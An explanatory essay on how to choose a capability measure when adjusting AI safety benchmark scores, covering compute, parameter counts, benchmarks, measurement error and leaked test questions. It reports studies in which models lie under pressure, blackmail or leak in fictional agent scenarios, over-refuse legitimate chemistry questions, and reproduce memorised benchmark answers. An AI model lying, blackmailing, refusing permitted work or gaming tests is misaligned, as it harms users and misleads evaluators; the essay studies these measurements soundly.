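# Choosing a capability measure when safety scores are adjusted for capability

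## What it means to adjust a safety score for capability

A safety benchmark is a set of questions or tasks meant to measure some safety property of an AI model, such as honesty or resistance to misuse. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, such as answer exam questions (MMLU) or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The two kinds of score often rise together. A larger model may beat its predecessor on a safety benchmark even if nobody worked on its safety, so a higher score doesn't prove that anyone did.

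To adjust a safety score for capability, researchers estimate the score that a model of a given capability would normally get, then look at how far above or below that estimate the model's actual score is. The estimate requires a measure of general capability, called the capability covariate after the statistical term for a variable in this role. The candidates are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training), the number of parameters, ratings from human votes, the score on a single benchmark, and a summary of many benchmarks. A model that looks unusually safe for its capability under one of these measures may look ordinary under another.

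### Why a raw score can rise with capability alone

Some truthfulness tests ask factual questions and give a point for each correct answer. A model can give a false answer because it does not know the true one, or because it knows the true one and states something else. Only the second is dishonest. Training on more text removes many errors of the first kind, so the score rises whether or not the model becomes more honest. A familiar example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models' scores on it closely track their general capability.

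*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples rests on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The benchmark puts the question to the model several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It also uses a prompt that gives the model some reason to lie. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Someone who checked only whether the answers were right might have reported the rise in accuracy as progress in honesty. The honesty correlation needs some caution, because the honesty score counts only lies. A model with no consistent belief about a proposition cannot lie about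 it, so weak models may score higher because they know less.

A safety judge can also mistake a lack of capability for a lack of safety, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026). The paper reports on four small open models that were fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task, using five datasets. The resulting models were given 1,840 unsafe prompts, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged their replies. Two of the datasets, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), teach a model to answer with one letter or word. Some models came to answer harmful requests with a single character too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen-3-4B, the share of replies marked harmful rose from 27% before fine-tuning on ARC to 49% after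 it.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that researchers should set a capability goal first, choose training settings that meet it, and then compare safety. Their results for SafeLoRA, a method that alters fine-tuning to preserve a model's safety behaviour, show why. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K gave 68.5% accuracy, with 6.9% of replies to the unsafe prompts marked harmful. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful replies to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. Another version had 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy. A reader who saw only the harm figures would choose the first version over the second, losing 18 points of accuracy on mathematics to reduce harmful replies by less than one point. The experiments cover small models and a single style of fine-tuning, so the effects may differ in size on frontier systems, but the case for reading accuracy and harm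 together does not depend on their size.

### The residual

With versions of one model, it is enough to read safety and capability side by side. Comparing many models from different developers takes a rule for combining the two, and the usual rule is a regression. Write S for the safety score and C for the capability covariate. Fit the straight line a + bC that comes closest to the scores of all the models, in the sense that the squared gaps between line and scores add up to as little as possible. The capability-controlled safety score of a model is then its residual, the gap that remains:

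residual = S − (a + bC)

For five invented models, the best-fitting line puts the safety score at 20 + 0.6C, where C is the capability score, so each extra point of capability goes with an extra 0.6 points on the safety test.

| Model | Capability C | Safety S | Expected safety, 20 + 0.6C | Residual | Rank by S | Rank by residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | 33 | 38 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
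| Birch | 45 | 55 | 47 | +8 | 3 | 1 |
| Cedar | 60 | 53 | 56 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Elm | 75 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fir | 90 | 72 | 74 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Fir has the best raw score, 72, but that is two points below what the line predicts for a model that capable. Birch's 55 is eight points above its prediction, so the two swap places in the adjusted ranking. Neither ranking is wrong. If the test measures something that matters in use, Fir's score is still better than Birch's, and a buyer choosing a model should care about that. Birch's +8 means only that something other than C raised its score. That could be good safety training, a lucky draw of prompts or a lenient judge, because the residual includes everything C doesn't predict.

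The method has a precedent in image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines which image classifiers stay accurate on photographs that differ from the standard test set. In one example, a model has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, while another has 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. The paper therefore defines "effective robustness" as accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that a fitted line predicts from the standard test.

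Two of their choices also matter for safety scores. First, they fitted the line only to models that nobody had tried to make robust, 78 of them in the main case, so that it described what happens by default. Including heavily safety-trained models in the fit moves the line closer to their scores and shrinks their residuals. Second, they fitted the line on a transformed scale. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the rule as a straight-line relationship between the log-odds of the expected accuracy and the log-odds of the standard accuracy. Using log-odds prevents the line from predicting scores above 100%, which a straight line through plain percentages can do.

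### Rank correlation and partial correlation

A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for identical to −1 for reversed. In the invented example, the safety and capability rankings differ only in that Birch and Cedar swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Ren and colleagues use "capabilities correlation" to mean the rank correlation, across models, between a safety benchmark and a capability score.

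The rank correlation is calculated across all the models on a benchmark, while each model has its own residual. If the correlation is close to 1, capability accounts for nearly all of the models' ordering, and the residuals are small and can easily be mostly noise. If it is close to 0, the fitted line will usually be nearly flat and adjustment will change little. But ranks ignore the distances between scores, so the rank correlation does not determine how large the residuals are. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation does. In the example it is 0.94, so the residuals account for about 12% of the variation in safety scores (1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12).

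Partial correlation answers a question about two variables at once: do they still go together after one has taken capability out of both? To compute it, regress each variable on C and correlate the two sets of residuals. Suppose a second safety test gives Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir scores of 36, 44, 59, 66 and 85. Its correlation with the first test is 0.89, and it would be tempting to say that the tests confirm each other. But the second test follows the line 10 + 0.8C, with residuals of +2, −2, +1, −4 and +3, and the correlation between these and the first test's residuals is −0.72. Capability produced all of the apparent agreement. (Five made-up points show the arithmetic and nothing else.)

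*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to real data from safety tests for AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Wang and colleagues convert every score to ranks, regress the ranks on capability ranks, and correlate what is left. They measure capability by averaging standardized scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards). That correlation is based on 19 models, and resampling the developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues also point out that both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation shows agreement between two measures of one behaviour and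 is only weak evidence about safety in general.

The size of the adjustment varies a great deal with the outcome. In the same study, the covariate alone correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and at +0.08 with jailbreak resistance. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, which means more capable models tended to do worse. The fitted line also depends on which models are included. The last correlation shrank to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40, although the uncertainty was wide enough that the two values may not really differ.

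### Three questions behind one adjustment

Any number can be used as C, and the choice changes what the residual means. People who adjust safety scores tend to have one of three questions in mind, often without saying which.

Some people want to know whether a model is safer than others built with the same resources. The covariate for that question is training compute or, more crudely, parameter count. The MASK comparison used training compute and found that models trained with more of it were more accurate but not more honest. If a developer gets more ability from the same compute, for example through better data, any effect of that extra ability on the safety score stays in the residual.

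Others ask whether a model is safer than equally capable models. Answering this requires measuring capability with benchmark scores, as in the agent study. People who suspect that a safety test actually measures capability would naturally ask this question.

Another possible covariate is a model's Arena rating, a score fitted to people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Adjusting for it shows whether a model is safer than others that users like as much. *PropensityBench* (2025) plots each model's propensity for unsafe behaviour against this rating and reports a weak relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated near the top but had one of the worst propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better than most of the models rated above it. The paper concludes that general capability is largely decoupled from safety. However, the plot compares safety with popularity among voters, so it supports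 that conclusion only to the extent that votes measure capability.

A model's adjusted safety score can depend on which capability measure is used. For example, two models might have the same training compute, but one learned more facts because its data was cleaner, and so it scores higher on a truthfulness test. It looks safer than the other model after adjusting for compute. Adjusting for a knowledge benchmark removes the lead, because the lead came entirely from knowledge. The result of adjusting for an Arena rating depends on whether voters noticed the extra knowledge.

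### What a covariate has to do

Whichever question is in play, a good covariate should pass six tests.

- It measures capability. If it measures something else, the regression subtracts that instead and leaves capability in the residual.
- It does so with little error. The regression can remove only what the covariate records, and the rest of capability then passes for safety, a trap that Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe in social science.
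- It covers the abilities that the safety test needs. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, while an agent-safety test also demands planning and the use of tools, as Wang and colleagues concede. In the fine-tuning experiments, Qwen-3-4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, so that score gave no warning of the one-character replies. A separate measure of how coherent the text was did.
- Safety training does not move it. Otherwise part of what the adjustment removes, or adds, is the effect of the safety work itself.
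- It is known for every model. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate training compute for only 21 of their 26 chat models, and a model without a value drops out of the comparison.
- It is comparable over time. If the scale drifts, or the best models all reach the top of it, an old model and a new one can have the same C and very different abilities.

When safety training changes a model's capability, the adjusted safety score can mislead even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose the training lowers Fir's capability score by ten points and leaves its safety score at 72. On the same line, Fir's expected safety score drops from 74 to 68, so its residual rises from −2 to +4. Fir now looks safer for its capability, although its safety score hasn't changed. SafeLoRA caused this kind of capability loss in the Llama models. On Qwen-3-4B, the same method raised GSM8K accuracy, from 72.8%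 to 79.1% in the most accurate version, so the adjustment would hide some of the safety benefit.

In statistics, a bad control is a variable that distorts a regression's result when it is added. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) provides graphical tools for spotting one. Even a perfect measure of capability can be a bad control, because adjusting for it also removes real safety gains that work through capability, as when a model avoids a harmful mistake because it understands the task better. Taori and colleagues saw that a change to a classifier could improve its residual while lowering its accuracy on both tests, so they asked that a useful method produce both a positive residual and a higher raw score on the new photographs than the same model had without it.

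## Training compute and parameter count

A model's parameter count is the number of values that training adjusts. Parameter count and training compute describe what a developer put into a model, while the other candidate covariates describe how the model performs. These two inputs are therefore suited to comparing models built with equal resources. Researchers also use them as proxies for capability, which is harder to justify.

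### Estimating training compute

Few developers publish a count of operations, so researchers usually estimate it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D (the words and word fragments that a model reads during training):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, pass the token through the model, and about four more compute the corrections to the parameters. Using a finished model involves no corrections, so it takes only about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the parameter count.

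A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameter count includes every expert, while its active parameter count includes only the parameters used for a single token. The formula needs the active count. If a model uses one parameter in twenty for each token, putting in the total count makes the estimate twenty times too high. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 30 billion for Kimi K2, both open models, with about 15 trillion training tokens each. The resulting estimates are 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who uses parameter count as the covariate also has to choose between the total and active counts.

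The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments, according to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports and comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Two models with the same C may therefore have required very different resources to develop, which matters if the adjustment is meant to hold resources equal.

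### The case for inputs

The developer sets the parameter count (N) and the amount of training data (D) before anyone tests the model, so nobody can choose them after seeing the safety scores. They also stay the same if a tester rewords a prompt or finds errors in an answer key.

Training on test questions doesn't change training compute or parameter count much. A few thousand leaked questions could raise a benchmark score a lot, but they add a negligible amount to 15 trillion tokens of training data. This protection matters more if leaks are common. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for inflated scores among frontier models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence of them.

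The third argument is that refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, has little or no effect on the covariate. An over-cautious model may refuse legitimate questions about chemistry and lose points on a capability benchmark, but its parameter count stays the same and, until about September 2024, its training compute barely changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the typical ratio of pretraining compute (learning to predict text) to post-training compute (everything afterwards, including refusal training) at 100 to 1 up to that date.

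None of this helps unless compute also tracks capability. In 2024 it seemed to track it very closely. Among base models, which have been through pretraining only, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5% between training compute and a single score condensed from twelve capability benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 base models from 21 families. A family is one developer's models of different sizes, built to a similar recipe. They built their own measure of general capability, and within each family whose models were comparable, a straight line in the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in that measure.

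The 96.5% figure is specific to that collection of models, whose training compute ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 6.3 × 10²⁴ for models such as Llama-3 70B, nearly 900 times as much. Over a range that wide, two models can differ severalfold in efficiency with little effect on the ranking. Frontier models are much closer together in compute. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so compute varies too little to explain much of the difference between them.

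### Three chat models

Inputs can be a misleading measure of capability, as three chat models from the same period show. Ruan and colleagues compiled the parameter and token counts below from developers' papers and other public information, and the capability scores are from Ren and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | C = 6ND (FLOP) | Capability score, chat version | Capability score, base version |
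|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 13.0 × 10²³ | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Llama-2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the other Llama chat model, but the two are nearly equal in capability. Meta trained the smaller model on 7.5 times as much text, so their training compute differs by only 17%. On a test where safety scores rise with model size, adjusting for parameter count would give Llama-2 70B a much higher expected score than the smaller model. Adjusting for compute would give both about the same expected score, which fits their similar capability, so compute looks like the better covariate here.

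Qwen-1.5 72B Chat took 1.8 times the training compute of Llama-3 8B but has a lower capability score. If more capable models score higher on the safety test, adjusting for compute sets Qwen's expected safety score too high, and it will look unsafe even if its safety training is ordinary.

The base versions don't support the conclusion that Meta's pretraining was more efficient. Ren and colleagues scored base and chat models in separate analyses, so the last two columns are on different scales, but the order within each column is meaningful. Among the base versions, Qwen 72B and Llama-2 70B are level and Llama-3 8B is well behind, which is the order that compute predicts. The order changed during post-training. The same happened within the Qwen family, where the 32B model scores higher than the 72B model among chat versions (0.93 to 0.76) but lower among base versions (1.91 to 2.14). Either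 post-training improved Llama-3 8B a great deal or it hurt Qwen-1.5 72B on these particular tests, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The apparent success of compute on the Llama pair is therefore partly luck, since the base versions were far from level.

### Better algorithms and better data

Comparing base models with each other is a better way to see differences in pretraining efficiency. Falcon 180B and Yi 34B have nearly equal capability scores on these benchmarks, 2.75 and 2.74. By the 6ND estimate, Falcon took about six times as much compute to train, 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with 6.1 × 10²³ for Yi.

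The choice of training data can produce larger gaps. Ruan and colleagues list BLOOM, a multilingual model, at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and 31% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Phi-2, a small model from a family trained on synthetic text, used a seventeenth of that compute and scored 58%. On XWinograd, a multilingual test, BLOOM scored 74% and Phi-2 scored 53%. Compute measures how much processing went into training but doesn't account for the content of the training data.

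A little algebra shows where these differences end up. Within a family, Ruan and colleagues' model has capability K rising with the logarithm of compute:

K ≈ θ log C + ν

Here θ is how fast the family turns extra compute into capability and ν is its starting level. To keep things simple, let every family have the same θ and its own ν, and let efficiency be unrelated to the amount of compute. Now suppose that a safety score depends on capability alone, at 0.6 points of safety per point of capability, as in the invented example of Alder, Birch and the rest. Then

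safety = constant + 0.6θ log C + 0.6ν

A regression on log C removes the middle term but leaves 0.6ν in the residual. If better data adds ten points to a model family's capability, the residual for every model in that family is six points higher, even though none of the increase comes from safety work. This is an error when the aim is to compare models at equal capability, though it may be acceptable when comparing them at equal resources.

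The score that models can reach with a given amount of compute can also change over time. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of open models to estimate, for six benchmarks, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this ceiling was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the most difficult problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They then fitted the ceiling on models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of newer models under the old ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models repeatedly exceeded the old ceiling. So the best attainable score at a given pretraining compute has stayed roughly the same from year to year on knowledge tests but has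 risen in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than its base version's accuracy does. That helps developers plan budgets, but a covariate has to measure how capable a particular model is, and Zhang and colleagues stress that scores vary substantially between models with similar compute. They also found that base models with more compute fairly often scored lower than those with less. This is compatible with the 96.5%, since a ranking over a 900-fold range can hold overall despite many small inversions.

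The obvious repair is to correct compute for efficiency. Ruan and colleagues do this by asking how much compute a model of the Llama-2 family would have needed to match the model in question. They fit a line from log compute to a capability measure for Llama-2 alone and read it backwards:

log(equivalent compute) = (capability − b) / w

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the Llama-2 line. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses a similar conversion for improvements made after training, comparing a smaller model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it. The paper warns that the answer gets noisy when the two models come from different families. It can also be biased: PaLM-540B had too little training data for its size, so a smaller model could match it more easily than it should have.

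Both conversions start from benchmark scores. The result is measured in FLOP, but a leaked test or an over-cautious refusal can change it, just as either can change the benchmark score. Correcting compute to account for efficiency therefore means giving up a covariate that doesn't depend on test results.

### Computation outside the pretraining run

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, undermines the claim that nobody can game an input. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a large model that generated synthetic data for it. Suppose a safety score normally rises five points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a developer uses a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to teach one trained with 10²³. If only the small model's own training run is counted, its expected safety score is ten points lower than if both are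 counted, so its residual is ten points higher. Even if the developer doesn't intend to game the measure, the adjusted score depends on an accounting choice that outsiders often can't check.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a bigger problem for recent models. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale this effectively, which produced reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer using them spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million on post-training in both cases. Epoch AI treats the factor as rough because the data are limited and the effect differs between benchmarks.

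GPT-5 is the best-known result. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it, a pattern that would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. On any safety test that rewards capability, adjusting for compute would therefore set a lower expected score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5's extra ability would be counted as safety. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute, so GPT-5 may be a single exception. Even so, the 2024 correlation isn't evidence about models trained in this newer way.

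The growth of post-training also weakens the argument about refusal training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training is growing tenfold every four months, a pace at which it would soon match pretraining. If safety training grew along with it, part of C would be compute spent on safety. The effect on the adjustment would still be modest. In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute raises the expected safety score by five points, so even a stage that doubled total compute would raise it by only 1.5.

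C also excludes the computation a model does while answering, which can affect its accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave misleading school mathematics problems to copies of one model, OLMo-2-32B, saved at successive points in its training. It made each copy work for longer by appending "Wait," to its answer. Copies with more training needed less computation at answer time to reach a given accuracy. A less trained model that answers at length can therefore be as accurate as a well-trained one that answers briefly, even though its C is lower.

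*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how success grows with the number of tokens a model may use. On most of its benchmarks, later models scored higher at the largest budget, and they often began to solve tasks at smaller budgets than earlier models did. They also gained more from each further tenfold increase in budget on some benchmarks, but not on all. The capability gap between two models therefore depends partly on the token budget testers allow, which training compute and parameter count don't reflect. If the safety test allows long answers, the capability measure should come from runs with the same token budget.

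Unlike training compute, parameter count can be used to estimate how much computation a model needs to run, which is about 2 × N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Llama-2 70B needs almost nine times as much computation per token as Llama-3 8B, despite their similar training compute. For a fixed amount of computation at answer time, the smaller model can therefore write almost nine times as many tokens.

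### When nobody knows the compute

All of these objections assume that C is available. Ruan and colleagues had to leave the compute column empty for GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B. Anyone can download Mistral 7B's parameters, but its developer did not say how much text it was trained on. Epoch AI says which of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 likely used more training compute, but gives no FLOP figure for either. Developers of closed models in 2026 have generally kept parameter and token counts private too, so a comparison of frontier models by training compute must either rely on outsiders' guesses or leave those models out.

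Release date is a substitute that is easy to obtain, since it is public for every model. It works tolerably for a series of flagship models but badly for a mixed collection. It carries information about capability because the best models keep improving, and it reflects some of the algorithmic progress that compute misses, such as the rising ceiling in mathematics that Zhang and colleagues found. But models released together can differ widely in capability. Meta released Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B on the same day, and their chat versions have capability scores of 1.10 and 4.58. A later model also isn't always more capable. Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer reach the level of the frontier in less than a year, so a new small model and last year's best large one can be about equal.

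### Release date as a confounder

Safety research also accumulates over time, which confounds compute and every other covariate that rises over the same period. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the LessWrong post that accompanied the safetywashing paper, shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training and apply more of it. A correlation between capability and a safety benchmark may then result from this timing and reveal little about the benchmark. The commenter added that someone could deliberately lower the correlation by choosing more models that have had safety interventions.

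Suppose capability has no effect on a safety score. Each year, the typical new model gains ten points of capability, and better safety training separately adds six points to its safety score. A regression of safety score on capability across the years then has a slope of 0.6 and leaves every model with a residual of zero, so the adjustment wrongly attributes the whole effect of safety training to capability. Using release date as the covariate gives the same residuals, because a model with the usual safety training for its year falls exactly on the fitted line.

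In his reply, adamk, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. He defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also suggested calculating them within a class of models that share the same mix of training techniques, or even within a single model family.

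That suggestion answers much of the objection. In the invented case, safety scores would stay flat across the sizes of a family released in the same year with the same safety training, and the apparent effect of capability would disappear. Among real models, the Qwen-1.5 chat models in Ren and colleagues' collection are about as close to this design as public models get, with eight sizes from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Compute also measures capability best within a family, where efficiency varies least. But families usually have only three to five sizes, according to Ruan and colleagues, which is too few to fit a reliable line. A line fitted to one family also cannot rank models from different developers.

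## Single benchmarks and the problem of measurement error

The simplest performance-based covariate is a model's score on one well-known benchmark. Researchers often use MMLU or GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA's science questions that passed the strictest expert checks.

A single benchmark is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can reproduce a result, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Sceptics can also read the questions. Calculating the share of correct answers requires no statistical model, so two groups that adjust for MMLU accuracy are adjusting for the same quantity if they run the test the same way.

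MMLU scores for the newest models are getting harder to find, though. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Anyone who wants to use MMLU as the covariate has to run it on those models or leave them out.

Kearns also objects that researchers tend to report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and small changes in wording can all shift the score without changing the capability. When the score is used as a covariate, one can calculate the effect of such errors exactly.

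### What error does to the adjustment

Let T be a model's true capability and X its score on the chosen test, so that X = T + e, where e is the error. The test's reliability r is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

r = var(T) / var(X)

The error includes luck in the choice of questions. It also includes anything stable that the test measures besides general capability, such as skill at the multiple-choice format. Suppose that e is unrelated to both capability and safety, and that the safety score depends on true capability:

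S = a + bT + u

Here u is everything else that affects the score, including safety training. The slope of the best-fitting line from X to S is then

cov(S, X) / var(X) = b × var(T) / var(X) = rb

The line is too flat because error spreads the models out along the capability axis without changing their safety scores. Subtracting rbX from S, and writing T + e for X, gives

residual = constant + u + (1 − r)bT − rbe

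Only u belongs in the adjusted score. The term (1 − r)bT is capability that the regression did not remove. The last term is the capability test's error with its sign reversed, so a model that was lucky on that test looks less safe.

With b = 0.6 and r = 0.7, the fitted slope is 0.42, and each point of capability adds 0.18 points to the residual. If one model is 30 points more capable than another and both had the same safety training, the more capable one looks 5.4 points safer after adjustment.

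Adding questions to a benchmark reduces error due to chance, but not other kinds of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows this for tests on which a language model grades the answers. A judge may give some systems higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality. This bias adds σ²/n to the error variance, where σ² is the variance of the bias and n is the number of judges. The term doesn't depend on the number of questions, so a test with a single judge has a maximum reliability that extra questions can't raise.

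### False agreement between safety tests

Measurement error matters most when someone uses the adjustment to argue that two safety tests measure something beyond capability. If two safety tests each correlate 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for true capability would reduce it to zero.

Now adjust for a test X that has a correlation of q with true capability. Each safety test correlates 0.8q with X, so the partial correlation is

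(0.64 − (0.8q)²) / (1 − (0.8q)²)

One can take values of q from the correlations Ren and colleagues found between individual tests and their twelve-benchmark capability score. For chat models, the correlation was 0.832 for MMLU and 0.615 for MATH.

| Covariate | Correlation with capability (q) | Correlation with each safety test | Partial correlation of the safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 |
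| Test as good as MATH | 0.615 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Test as good as MMLU | 0.832 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Invented better test | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Perfect measure | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Adjusting for the MATH-like test removes very little of the false agreement. Even a correlation of 0.95 leaves some of it.

The two borrowed figures are only illustrations. They are rank correlations, while the formula is for ordinary ones, and they are correlations with a score that only estimates capability. MMLU and MATH are also among the twelve tests in that score, which raises their correlation with it. MATH's low figure may not be due to random error, since Ren and colleagues suggest that MATH measures a more distinct ability. If the safety test involves no mathematics, this affects the adjustment in the same way as random error would. If the safety test requires mathematics, the error is related to safety and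 the simple formula fails.

Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrate the same effect with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious relation in 92% of cases.

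More data makes this worse, because a larger sample measures the leftover correlation more precisely. That correlation isn't zero, so it becomes more likely to be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate examples for a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept. The false-positive rate is 7% with 30 observations and 25% with 30,000, even though the underlying correlations are weaker in the larger sample. The same would happen with the MMLU-like test. A partial correlation of 0.35 is not significant at the usual 5% level with 26 models, but it is with 40.

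False positives are typically most common at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the assumptions above, reliability is the square of the correlation with true capability, which gives 0.69 for the MMLU-like test and 0.38 for the MATH-like one, both within that range. Researchers using either test could accurately say that they had included a capability score in the regression, but not that they had removed the effect of capability. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes this as a common fault in other fields, where researchers write that they "controlled for" a variable when they had not.

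### Ceilings

Reliability depends on which models take the test, because r depends on the size of the error relative to the spread in the models' true capability. On a 200-question test, luck in the choice of questions gives a model that gets about 60% right a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 0.95. If only the best models are included, with true scores all near 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the reliability drops to 0.47. A test that is a good covariate for a broad collection of models can therefore be a poor one when the sample includes only frontier models.

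*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 text benchmarks and defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Choosing a recent benchmark is only weak protection, because the rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than 60 months old and 42.9% for those less than 24 months old, and the age trend was not statistically significant.

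The error also stops being random at the top of the scale. If two models both score 100%, the adjustment gives them the same expected safety score however much they differ in capability, so any effect of that difference ends up in the residual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench. A more capable successor could gain at most two points on the first and none on the second. If capability raises scores on the safety test, the successor will look safer for its capability than it is.

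### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the set for leaks and faults.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's identifier alone. The audit also found signs that earlier exposure makes success more likely, but did not estimate how many points this had added to models' scores.

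If leaked test questions raised every model's capability score by the same amount, the fitted line would shift sideways and the residuals would not change. Leaks distort the adjusted scores when one developer's models gain more than others. At a slope of 0.6, a five-point gain from leaks raises a model's expected safety score by three points, so the model looks three points less safe than it should. On safety tests where more capable models do worse, the slope is negative and the leak makes the model look safer. A developer could then improve its adjusted safety score by training on the capability test.

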